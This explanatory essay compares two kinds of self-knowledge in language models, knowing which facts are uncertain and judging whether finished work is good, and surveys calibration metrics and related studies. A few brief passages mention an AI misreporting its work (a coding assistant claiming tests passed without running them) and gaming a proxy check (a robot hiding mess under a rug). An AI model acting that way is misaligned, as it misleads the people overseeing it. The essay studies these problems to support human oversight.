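# Knowing what you don't know and knowing you said it badly: two kinds of self-knowledge in language models

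## What is the difference between not knowing a fact and doing a task badly?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce text that is wrong or poor. Researchers study how well a model can recognise this for itself, which involves two abilities. One is recognising doubt about a fact, such as the year in which a government signed a treaty. The other is recognising that a finished piece of work, such as a summary or a computer program, is not good. Both matter to people who use models for work they cannot check line by line, because a model that could identify its own weak work would help them decide what to check.

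Suppose a doctor asks a model for a one-paragraph summary of a ten-page drug trial report. The summary correctly gives the number of patients, the dose, the comparison with a placebo and the average fall in blood pressure, but it omits the report's finding that one in nine patients who took the drug fainted. If someone asked the model how sure it was of each sentence, it would be right to report very high confidence every time, because the report supports each one. The doctor would still come away thinking the drug was safer than the trial showed.

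The case is invented, but omissions like this are common. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries of patient records in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 hallucinations, meaning statements that the record does not support. The gap was much smaller in another evaluation it cites, of emergency department summaries by the older model GPT-4, where 47% of summaries had omissions and 42% had hallucinations. For reports of trials, the CONSORT checklist sets out what to include, and it lists harms. *Feasibility and impact of a large language model pipeline*, a paper on abstracts of surgical trials, cites an earlier study which found that abstracts written by OpenAI's GPT were more readable than the originals but followed the checklist substantially less.

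Checks on accuracy can miss such a fault. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) evaluated trial summaries that OpenAI models wrote for a doctors' newsletter. With a detailed prompt, the summaries gave the patient population correctly in 97.9% of cases and the primary outcome in 92.7%. Side effects were not among the six items scored. In a later search for false statements, the rubric marked a summary "not applicable" if it left out an item that was in the abstract. That is a sensible way to count false statements, but a summary like the doctor's could have passed both checks with full marks.

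In the reverse case, a student asks whether a certain law led to a famous court ruling. The model's answer is clear, considers two explanations and argues well that the law prompted the ruling, which it places a year after the law. In fact, parliament passed the law a year after the ruling, so the conclusion is impossible. An editor who read only for structure and argument would find nothing to correct, because the error is in one date, which the model should have doubted.

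The two faults also take different amounts of work to correct. A reader who doubts a date can look it up in an encyclopedia in a minute, but the missing side effect leaves no line in the summary to check. Lin and colleagues consider omissions the harder fault to find, since someone looking for hallucinations can go through a summary's claims one by one, but someone looking for omissions has no such list to work from. A checker has to read the whole source, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them.

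### Two abilities, and several ways for work to be good

*Factual uncertainty* is a model's estimate of how likely it is that a claim is false or that it does not know the answer to a question. The student's answer called for this. *Output self-evaluation* is a model's judgement of how good its finished work is, beyond whether each stated fact is true. The doctor's summary called for this. Factual errors make the work worse, and a false date can ruin an otherwise good answer, but a summary can be entirely accurate and still be incomplete.

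Work can also be good by one standard and bad by another. *Faithfulness* is whether an output says what its source says, or reports what was actually done. In *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), annotators judge each sentence of a summary against the source document, which the framework keeps separate from knowledge of the outside world. Faithfulness therefore differs from truth. If the trial summary added that doctors have prescribed similar drugs for decades, the sentence might be true and still have no basis in the report. If the report itself contained an error, a faithful summary would repeat it (the framework sets this case aside by assuming that the document and outside knowledge agree). The second half of the definition matters for models that carry out tasks. If a coding assistant writes that all the tests passed but never ran them, a reader can discover this from the session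 log, but not from a reference book.

*Quality* is how well an output meets the standards of its task, such as clarity, completeness and sound design. The trial summary fails on quality. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) scored completeness separately from faithfulness. They listed key facts for each document, suited to its type, and had annotators mark which ones a reader could infer from the summary. Three leading commercial models of 2024 averaged 87% on faithfulness in English and 52.5% on completeness. These models are old, and a short text has to leave something out, so the completeness score does not mean that half the summaries were bad. But the gap shows that a high faithfulness score is a poor guide to completeness.

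Some faults fall between the two. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin* that medical researchers use "spin" to mean presenting results in ways that mislead readers about how well a treatment works. A summary could do this even if all its numbers match the trial, by dwelling on a minor result that came out well. Each sentence would be faithful to the trial but the summary as a whole would not, and one could equally call this a fault of quality.

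*Helpfulness* is how well an output serves the purpose of the person who asked for it. The paragraph that failed the doctor might help a statistician who only wanted to know how the trial was run. If the trial had enrolled nobody over sixty, even a faithful and complete summary would be little use to a doctor worried mainly about one elderly patient. Judging helpfulness requires information about the reader that neither the source nor the summary contains.

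### When "is my answer correct?" is about a fact

One much-studied question, whether a model can tell if its own answer is correct, involves both abilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had models propose an answer and then estimate the probability that it was correct, which they call P(True). They separately trained models to predict whether they would get a question right, without reference to any particular answer. They call this P(IK), for "I know". They describe P(IK) as a question about the model and P(True) as a question about the world, even though the model supplied the answer it was judging.

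For trivia questions, P(True) measures factual uncertainty, although it looks like a judgement about an output. The output is a single name or date with nothing else to judge, so doubting the answer means doubting the fact.

Kadavath and colleagues asked the same question about arithmetic, mathematical word problems and short computer programs, where it means something else. A twenty-line program is correct if its steps together do the job, and it contains no claim that anyone could look up. A model could know every rule of the programming language and still write a function that fails on an empty list. Similarly, a proof may cite only true theorems and still have a third step that does not follow from its second. Judging such an answer means inspecting the work, so it is a form of output self-evaluation. It is a narrow form because it covers only correctness, and a program that runs correctly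 can still be too tangled for anyone to maintain.

The two failures can overlap. A program may fail because the model got the name of a library function wrong, which is a gap in factual knowledge. Results can also mix the two. One chart in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* pools trivia, arithmetic, word problems, code and a word-prediction task with equal weight, so a good overall score there cannot be credited to either ability alone.

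"Correct" is the wrong standard for other work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. Success on a crisp task, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, can be verified, and experts reliably agree about it. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Summarising the trial report is at least partly fuzzy. A model could have good reason to say the summary was correct and still leave the doctor no better informed.

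### What a useful flag requires

A *flag* is a model's statement that a piece of its own work is weak, uncertain or incomplete. To give the doctor a useful flag, the model has to detect the fault, count it as a fault by the doctor's standard, and report it. It might not detect that the summary omits the fainting figure given in the report. It might detect the omission but treat it as sensible trimming, since a short summary leaves out most of a ten-page report. Or it might class the omission as serious and still not mention it. In each case the doctor sees a tidy summary with no warning, but the remedies would be quite different.

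The middle step, deciding what matters, is easy to overlook, but some evidence suggests it affects the result. Lin and colleagues compared two systems for finding omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. Both used the same model to check whether a summary covered a given sentence of the patient's notes. To decide which sentences mattered, one system relied on patterns learned from thousands of past summaries by clinicians, while the other used a language model's judgment. In a blinded review of 25 hospital stays, at least one of two clinicians confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from the first system and 3.3 from the second. The language model that judged importance had written none of the summaries, so the comparison did not test self-evaluation. It does suggest that spotting what is absent and judging whether it matters are separate problems.

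Standards also vary between readers. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, had people write criticisms of summaries and grade them from minor to critical. For part of the data, the reviewers also marked whether the problem was missing information, wrong information or poor writing. In one example, an answer to a question about a story's setting described a medieval kingdom. The criticism was that it should have said the kingdom is in a video game. That is the main thing to know for someone who asked about the setting, though it might be a minor detail in a plot summary. The researchers add that on subjective tasks, where people's preferences differ, every possible answer may draw criticism from someone.

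With a trivia answer, the middle step takes almost no work, because a wrong date is a fault by anybody's standard. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) trained models to flag likely errors on factual reasoning tasks, either with a confidence score at the end or with a marker wherever the reasoning looked unreliable. They did not have to teach the models what a reader would consider a fault.

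A model may be able to tell that an answer is flawed without being able to state the flaw, just as a person can tell a cat from a dog in a photograph without being able to explain how. Saunders and colleagues distinguish these two abilities, and their measurements suggested that even large models had relevant knowledge that they could not or did not put into criticisms. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) similarly distinguishes the confidence a model represents internally from the confidence it expresses.

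Psychologists call the capacity to monitor and regulate one's own thinking metacognition. They divide it into *monitoring*, which is assessing how one is doing, and *control*, which is acting on that assessment. A student who senses that a chapter has not sunk in is monitoring, and one who therefore reads it again is exercising control. Detecting a fault and recognising it as one are part of monitoring, while reporting it, revising the work and asking for help are part of control. The term "metacognition" needs some care when applied to language models, because it has no agreed definition there. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) report this in their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, and note that many papers use the word for any process in which a model looks over its output and revises it.

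### Why oversight might lean on flags

Interest in flags comes largely from a problem that *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) named *scalable oversight*. Its example is a robot that cleans an office. Ideally, the robot would be judged by how happy the user would be after inspecting the result for a few hours, but nobody has hours to spend on every cleaning. Training has to rely on signs that are easier to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can satisfy those by hiding the mess under the rug. The paper proposes letting the system request a proper evaluation in the cases where it would learn most from one. It also proposes having a person check potentially dangerous actions. A person can't check every action, so the paper identifies getting the system to judge well which ones are risky as a key difficulty. A flag serves much the same purpose for finished work by helping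 a person decide what to check.

Later writers gave the term "scalable oversight" a more ambitious meaning. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs, and lists self-critique among the techniques worth testing. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from an internal document at the AI company Anthropic, explains that this becomes hard when a model's work is too complex for people to follow, because they can no longer tell whether it is sound and so have no ground truth to correct the model against.

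The volume of AI output may cause trouble sooner. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code. They describe people managing by exception, stepping in only when something appears to need them. Something has to flag those cases, such as automatic review by other software or the model's own report of its confidence. The model's report is tempting to rely on because it is easy to get and people already use it. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) calls self-report the first signal people use to verify a model's output. They investigate when the model expresses doubt and trust it when it is confident.

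People would most like to trust a model's assessment of its own work on the tasks where it is least clear whether they should. Bowkis and colleagues single out fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed. If developers train a model on human approval of such work, the mistakes that survive will tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. It would be very useful for the model to flag those mistakes, but reviewers would have trouble telling whether unflagged work was sound.

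## How is each kind of self-knowledge measured?

To measure factual uncertainty, researchers need to know how confident a model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. They usually ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or calculate it from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote, and they check the answers against a key. Output self-evaluation often has no key, because people disagree about whether a summary, for example, is good, so researchers have to use weaker substitutes.

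### Calibration and ranking

Suppose two models answer the same ten history questions and each gets seven right. Model A gives 70% confidence for every answer. Model B gives 90% for each right answer and 80% for each wrong one.

If a model is well calibrated, the answers it gives with 70% confidence turn out to be right 70% of the time. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a model falls short of this. Researchers sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

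ECE = sum over groups of (n / N) × |a − c|

Here n is the number of answers in the group, N the total number of answers, a the share of the group that is right and c the group's average confidence. All ten of Model A's answers fall into one group, where confidence is 70% and 70% of the answers are right, so its ECE is 0. Model B has a group of seven with a gap of 0.1 and a group of three with a gap of 0.8. Its ECE is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.31.

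The *Brier score* works answer by answer. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × sum over answers of (p − y)²

A lower score is better. Model A scores (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.210, and Model B scores (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.199.

A user would care most about whether the confidence scores help to find the wrong answers, which neither number measures directly. Researchers measure this with *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, they pick a cut-off and plot the share of right answers with confidence above it against the share of wrong answers above it, then repeat this for every possible cut-off. The area is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong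 one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the confidence scores matters, so raising them all by five points would leave the AUROC unchanged.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in right answers | 70% | 90% |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 70% | 80% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.31 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.199 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

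Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't show which three answers are wrong. Model B is badly overconfident, but anyone who noticed the pattern could catch all three mistakes by checking every answer marked 80%. Model B's problem is easier to fix because a developer could convert its scores to more realistic ones, whereas conversion wouldn't help with Model A because its ten scores are identical.

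The Brier score barely distinguishes the two models. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) explains that the score is the spread of the outcomes plus the calibration error, minus resolution, which is the degree to which right and wrong answers get different levels of confidence. The paper gives an example much like Model B. Model A has no calibration error and no resolution, so its score is 0.21 + 0 − 0 = 0.21. Model B's resolution slightly more than offsets its large calibration error, so its score is 0.21 + 0.199 − 0.21 = 0.199.

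In *The Metacognitive Probe*, Oliveira (2026) found confidence almost as flat as Model A's when asking Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash twelve factual questions. Flash gave a confidence of 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other, although the marking software counted only eight as right. A company that had a person check only answers with confidence below 80 would have checked none of them. Unlike Model A, Flash was also poorly calibrated. The test was very small, however, and on another set of 24 questions Flash's confidence did rise and fall with its accuracy.

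### Separating knowledge from monitoring

AUROC tends to be higher when questions are easier, which complicates comparisons between models or tasks. When questions are so hard that a model can only guess, it will get some right by luck, and nothing could distinguish those answers from the wrong ones. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, compared 17 measures using data from people who made simple two-way choices and rated their confidence. AUROC rose sharply as the choices got easier, although there was little reason to think the people had become better at monitoring themselves.

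Psychologists deal with this by asking how good the confidence ratings are *given* how well someone does the task. The method comes from signal detection theory, which describes mathematically how well an observer can tell two kinds of thing apart. In one task used by Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, a model reads a sentence and decides whether someone has deleted a "the" from it. The hit rate is the share of altered sentences that the model identifies as altered. The false-alarm rate is the share of intact sentences that it wrongly identifies as altered. Sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is

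d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16%, the two z values are about 1 and −1, so d' is about 2. The formula needs both rates because a model that called every sentence altered would have a perfect hit rate without detecting anything.

*Meta-d'* puts the confidence ratings on the same scale as d'. It is the d' that an ideal observer, whose confidence makes full use of the evidence behind each decision, would need to produce the model's confidence ratings. Dividing meta-d' by d' gives the *M-ratio*. An M-ratio of 1 means that no evidence was lost between the decision and the confidence rating. If d' is 2 and meta-d' is 1.4, the M-ratio is 0.7, which Fleming and Lau interpret as a loss of 30% of the available evidence.

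Servajean and Servajean tested GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 on the missing-word task. The models also judged whether a phrase was positive or negative, and whether a sentence came from speech or writing. Each model judged at least 10,000 sentences per task. The M-ratios ranged from 0.65 to 0.90, so all three models had room to improve.

GPT-5 monitored itself about equally well on positive and negative phrases and on speech and writing, with an M-ratio of 0.86 on one and 0.87 on the other. But it was worse at telling speech from writing, where its d' was 2.3, compared with 3.2 on the phrases. Its AUROC was also lower, at 0.73 compared with 0.87, which without the M-ratio would look like a marked decline in self-monitoring.

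The two measures can rank results in opposite orders. DeepSeek had a higher AUROC when judging positive and negative phrases than Mistral had when judging speech and writing (0.80 against 0.67), but a lower M-ratio (0.69 against 0.77). Servajean and Servajean chose this pair to illustrate the problem, but when the models did the same task, the two measures mostly ranked them in the same order.

Rahnev found that the M-ratio also shifts slightly with difficulty, in the opposite direction from AUROC, and that people's scores varied considerably from day to day. Small differences in M-ratio are therefore weak evidence of a difference in self-knowledge.

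### Why Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios

The M-ratio also requires a task with two possible responses, and most questions people ask a chatbot have more than two. Cacioli (2026) applied the M-ratio to open-ended trivia in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* but later withdrew the results.

The study tested four small open models with seven to nine billion parameters each: Mistral 7B, Google's Gemma 2 and two versions of Meta's Llama 3. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, both trivia collections, at each of seven *temperature* settings, for a total of 224,000 trials. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words and word fragments in each answer. The paper cites earlier work in which models stated their confidence on a scale of 0 to 100, and more than 78% of the scores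 fell on three round numbers, which is too coarse for fine measurement.

An early version reported M-ratios from 0.85 for Mistral to 1.05 for Gemma 2, and concluded that AUROC and the M-ratio ranked the models in opposite orders. The July 2026 version drops this. A question like "Who painted *Guernica*?" does not offer two alternatives, so there is no true d' to calculate. Cacioli had used "right" and "wrong" as the alternatives, so d' and meta-d' both came from the same table of right and wrong answers at each confidence level. Their ratio was bound to be near 1, however well the model monitored itself.

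The marking was also faulty. The software often rejected a correct answer if the model had put it inside a longer sentence, and some models are wordier than others. People checked 1,200 answers and found that the software had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Better marking raised Mistral's measured accuracy on TriviaQA by 13 percentage points.

In place of the M-ratio, Cacioli now uses a measure from information theory:

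metacognitive information = I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is how uncertain an observer would be about whether an answer was right without seeing the confidence score. I(correct; confidence) is how much of that uncertainty the score removes. In the history example, Model A would get 0 and Model B would get 1. The measure works for any question that has a right answer. These are the corrected results at a temperature of 1:

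| Model | Accuracy, TriviaQA | AUROC, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, TriviaQA | Metacognitive information, Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (base) | 48% | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3 (instruct) | 58% | 0.83 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B | 56% | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 | 63% | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

On TriviaQA, AUROC and the new measure rank the models identically, so the opposite rankings disappear. Knowing more still did not go with better monitoring. Gemma 2 got the most questions right and had the least informative confidence, while the base version of Llama 3 got the fewest right and had the most informative confidence. Four models are too few to establish a rule, and on Natural Questions the rankings for accuracy and information were unrelated. Wang, Wu and Ye (2025), however, used a ratio similar to the M-ratio in *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition*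 and found that models with better overall performance also had stronger metacognitive ability.

Changing the temperature gives better evidence that accuracy and metacognitive information are separate. As the temperature rose, accuracy fell, but metacognitive information stayed nearly level in three of the four models. The measure also had practical value, because the more information a model's confidence carried, the more its accuracy improved when it could skip the questions it was least confident about.

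In the corrected analysis, confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. Under the withdrawn M-ratios, science and technology had been Mistral's best subject, at 1.07, ahead of geography, history and the arts. The change shows how much such findings can depend on which measure is used and how answers are marked.

### Substitutes for judging finished work

These methods are hard to apply to a summary or an essay. Researchers can compare a confidence of 70% with how often the model is right, but a mark of seven out of ten doesn't correspond to any such frequency. There is also no d' for the quality of a paragraph. Liu and colleagues observe that signal detection methods typically need either a restricted set of responses or an outside judgement of what is correct, which makes them harder to extend to open-ended work.

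One common approach is to have a model and several people rate the same outputs, then calculate how closely the model's ratings match the people's. But the people may disagree with one another. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed three studies of models rating software work. In one, six people rated how well each of 400 short notes explained the reason for a change to a program. All six gave the same rating to only 21% of the notes. For about half, the ratings differed by at least two points on a five-point scale.

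Researchers usually treat the median of human raters' marks as the right answer. He and colleagues argue that subjective standards may have no single right answer, and that a model's score means little unless we know how well a person would have done. They therefore compared each person's marks with the median of the others' marks. In this comparison, the best model in each of the original studies did worse overall than a human rater. Some models had appeared to beat people on the items where people disagreed most. For code summaries, though, a person put in the model's place showed the same apparent advantage, so the advantage came from how the researchers had selected the items. These studies did not test self-evaluation, but a model's ratings of its own work would be judged against the same uncertain standard.

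Disagreement can also lead researchers to trust the wrong model. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out that a rater who thinks both "yes" and "no" are reasonable must choose between them if the form allows only one answer. They had five commercial models rate whether online comments were toxic. The model that looked best by the usual check against human ratings performed 34% worse than the one they chose after allowing for comments with more than one reasonable rating.

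Researchers can also count how many known flaws a model finds. This suits cases where people can agree in advance on what is wrong, such as a missing side effect or an invalid step in a proof. The test must include sound work too, because a model that flagged everything would find every flaw. Oliveira gave models both sound and faulty chains of reasoning and asked whether each contained an error and, if so, at which step. The score covers only flaws that somebody has already identified. If a model flags something that isn't on the list, it may be wrong or may have found a flaw the experts missed. Flaws that researchers plant may also be easier for a model to spot than its own, since whatever led it to leave out the fainting figure might also lead it to rate the omission as harmless.

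Researchers can instead show a model two drafts and ask which is better, so it no longer matters whether the model is a harsh or generous marker. Comparing answers can also reduce two other problems with marks. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, a 2025 paper on models that rate other models' answers, had each model rate every answer ten times. It reports that at least one rating in five differed from the model's most frequent rating for that answer, and that different answers often got the same mark. But choosing the better draft doesn't show whether it is good enough. The doctor in the earlier example receives one summary and needs to know exactly that, and a model could correctly choose the better of two summaries that both leave out the fainting.

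Researchers can measure self-knowledge about quality more like self-knowledge about facts by asking the model to predict people's judgments. For example, the model could estimate the probability that most of a panel of doctors would accept a summary, instead of rating the summary seven out of ten. The panel's verdict then serves as the answer key, so researchers can calculate both ECE and AUROC. The result still depends on who is on the panel, but it lets researchers compare the two kinds of self-knowledge directly.

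### What a fair test would look like

A test of whether the two kinds of self-knowledge are separate would be fairer if it took both judgements from the same model, about the same outputs. When a test battery measures each kind on a different task, a gap in scores might come from the tasks or the marking. For example, a model might do well at spotting its errors in trivia and badly at judging its own essays because the essays are harder to judge, or because the people who marked them were inconsistent.

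Task difficulty also needs to be constant. *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, a paper on human self-monitoring, warns that measures such as AUROC can make monitoring in two domains look related when only task performance is related. Differences in difficulty could also make two related abilities look separate.

Rating habits could also distort the result. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of models that mark essays, examined severity, the tendency to mark low or high overall, and halo, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. Severity isn't a problem if researchers use AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of the marks. Halo is more serious. If a model gave a summary high marks for completeness just because it was sure of the facts, its two judgements would appear to be one ability.

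Suppose Model C and Model D each write 200 one-paragraph summaries of drug trials. Fact-checkers find false statements in 60 of each model's summaries. A panel of doctors, reading copies with the false statements corrected, rejects 60 of each model's summaries as incomplete or confusing. The two faults are unrelated: for each model, 42 summaries only have false statements, 42 are only incomplete or confusing, 18 have both faults and 98 have neither. Each model then estimates the probability that every statement in each of its summaries is true and the probability that the panel would accept the summary. It makes the two estimates in separate conversations so that one is less likely to influence the other. A doctor who is not on the panel also predicts the panel's verdicts. The results below are invented.

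| | AUROC for factual uncertainty | AUROC for output self-evaluation | AUROC for the outside doctor's predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Model D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Model C is good at telling which of its summaries contain false statements, but hardly better than chance at telling which ones the panel rejected. The outside doctor predicted the panel's verdicts well, so they were not too erratic to predict. Model D is better at predicting the panel's rejections than at spotting false statements, so Model C's gap can't be explained by quality being harder to judge than facts. Model D's score of 0.80 on quality can't come from spotting false statements either, because the two faults are unrelated and a model that detected only false statements would score about 0.5.

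If Model D had instead scored 0.95 on facts and 0.65 on quality, it would have scored higher than Model C on both, and the results would fit a single general ability that is harder to apply to quality. Small gaps would not be enough to distinguish one ability from two, because with 60 faulty summaries of each kind, a difference of 0.05 could easily arise by chance.

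## How well do models know which facts they know?

Recognizing factual uncertainty is the better studied of the two abilities, because researchers can check a model's answers against an answer key. Models can usually tell their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance, and sometimes very well. They do worse when they have to act on their uncertainty, for example by declining to answer or handing the question to someone else.

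### P(True) and P(IK)

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues set the pattern for later work with a study of four Anthropic models that had between 800 million and 52 billion parameters. The models had been trained only to predict text, without the chat training that can worsen calibration.

To measure P(True), the researchers showed a model its own answer to a question and took the probability it gave to "true" rather than "false". Without examples in the prompt, the models' scores were poorly calibrated and mostly near 50%. With twenty examples, the largest model's scores were reasonably well calibrated. Showing a model five of its own answers before asking about one of them also helped. For example, if a model has named Thomas Jefferson twice as the third US president, and James Monroe and two other people once each, it has some reason to doubt Monroe. The extra answers helped less with computer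 programs and written solutions to maths problems.

Answers that a model gave a P(True) above 50% were more likely to be right than its answers overall, and the gap was wider for larger models. But models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models than when they were their own. This may be because a model's own mistakes are the ones it rates as plausible.

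For P(IK), which a model estimates before it has an answer to judge, the researchers had each model try every trivia question 30 times, then trained it to predict its success rate. On new trivia questions, the largest model's predictions were well calibrated, with an AUROC of 0.86. The predictions also depended on material in the prompt. Asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model predicted an 18% chance that it would answer correctly. When a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, the prediction rose to 78%.

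Predictions for other kinds of tasks were less reliable. The table compares two versions of the largest model, one trained only on trivia and the other on the first four tasks listed. Neither was trained on the maths word problems.

| Task | AUROC, trivia training only | Brier score, trivia training only | AUROC, four-task training | Brier score, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
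| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Word prediction | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programs | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On word prediction, the trivia-trained model had a Brier score of 0.431, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every item a 50% chance. It gave low chances to almost every item. On arithmetic, it ranked the problems very well by how likely it was to solve them, but its probabilities were off, and training on arithmetic cut the Brier score from 0.194 to 0.042. So on a new kind of question, the order of the scores could be informative even when a score of 70% did not mean a 70% chance of a correct answer. Most of the inaccurate scores were too low.

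A high P(IK) might only mean that a question is easy for any model. To check, the researchers compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different text. Each model's average P(IK) was five to seven percentage points higher on questions that only it could answer than on questions that only the other could answer. P(IK) therefore reflected what the particular model knew, but only slightly.

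### Making models act on their doubts

Models learn from human writing, including people's expressions of doubt, so a model that states its confidence might only be imitating those expressions. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, Ackerman (2025) therefore borrowed a method from research on animals, which cannot report their confidence but can opt out of a difficult trial.

In the *Delegate Game*, a model either answers a hard question or passes it to a teammate. The team's aim is to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt includes the teammate's record on earlier questions, so the model can judge how good the teammate is. Ackerman had already tested each model on all the questions and could check whether it kept the ones it knew.

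The main result is a partial correlation between a model's earlier success on a question and its decision to answer it, after controlling for visible clues such as the question's topic and length. A value of 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Many of the 17 models scored significantly above 0, and newer models generally scored higher. But the highest score on any of the four question sets was 0.3, which accounts for about 9% of the variation that the visible clues leave unexplained.

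Earlier success is a crude measure of confidence, because a model sometimes guesses right. For some models, Ackerman could also see the probability the model gave each option in a multiple-choice question. A model that spread its probability widely should be more likely to delegate, and the correlation between spread and delegation reached nearly 0.5 for the best model. Models did not do significantly better with factual questions than with reasoning questions on either measure.

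The models also relied on misleading clues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they had done better than average on them. Nearly 30% of the clues that significantly predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction.

Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet made its team perform better than either the model or the teammate alone. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on a set of science questions and 8.6 on a set of factual ones. Poor self-knowledge may not be the only reason the other models failed. Some were very reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record, and OpenAI's models almost always leaned towards answering themselves.

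Ackerman's other test, the *Second Chance Game*, measures whether a model can predict its own answers. The model reads that its earlier answer to a question was wrong, without seeing that answer, and has to give a different one. In a comparison prompt, it reads that its answer was lost and has to choose again. Many models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong, but even the best changed them only about half as often as they should have. Models that did well on this test did not always do well at delegating, so judging their own confidence and predicting their own answers may be separate skills.

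### Hard questions and unanswerable ones

A model may be unable to answer because it lacks the knowledge, or because the question has no single answer. It should look for help in the first case and ask the user for more information in the second. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, tested whether 18 models could tell the difference. Their benchmark, UA-Bench, has over 3,500 questions. Some, such as what people born deaf hear when they think, or a maths problem with a number missing, have no single answer. Others have a definite answer but are very hard without outside help. A model could answer, say that the question was uncertain, or say that the answer was beyond it.

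Ren and colleagues scored each kind of admission separately with the *F1 score*:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of the relevant cases that the model labelled correctly, and precision is the share of its labels that were correct. The table gives some results as percentages. "Own limits" refers to answerable questions that the model failed to answer correctly.

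| Model | Right answers, knowledge | F1 for unanswerable questions, knowledge | F1 for own limits, knowledge | F1 for own limits, maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4 | 69.8 | 4.0 | 24.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 32.3 | 72.0 | 29.0 | 70.7 |
| GPT-4o | 10.4 | 78.2 | 66.6 | 80.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.3 | 74.2 | 67.4 | 86.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 73.2 | 53.2 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, thinking | 14.4 | 67.9 | 40.5 | 0.0 |
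| GPT-5 mini, thinking | 2.4 | 69.8 | 48.9 | 89.5 |

Models were fairly good at recognising unanswerable questions but much less consistent at recognising their own limits. Gemini 3 Flash answered the most knowledge questions correctly. Claude Sonnet 4 answered only a quarter as many correctly but was more than twice as good at recognising its limits.

A low score for knowing its own limits can mean that a model gave wrong answers without warning that they might be wrong, or that it called the question unclear when it didn't know the answer. For example, one question asked what joke someone had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a leap day before 2008. The question has a definite answer, but models that didn't know it often called the question vague.

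"Thinking" models write out their reasoning before they answer. The thinking version of Qwen3-235B got slightly more maths problems right than the ordinary version, but its F1 for own limits fell from 84.8 to zero. Ren and colleagues suggest that training for strong reasoning leads a model to assume a solution must exist, so it attributes its failures to flaws in the question. The pattern is not universal, since GPT-5 mini had the best maths score for own limits of any model tested, and thinking raised Qwen3-32B's score on knowledge questions from 55 to 65.

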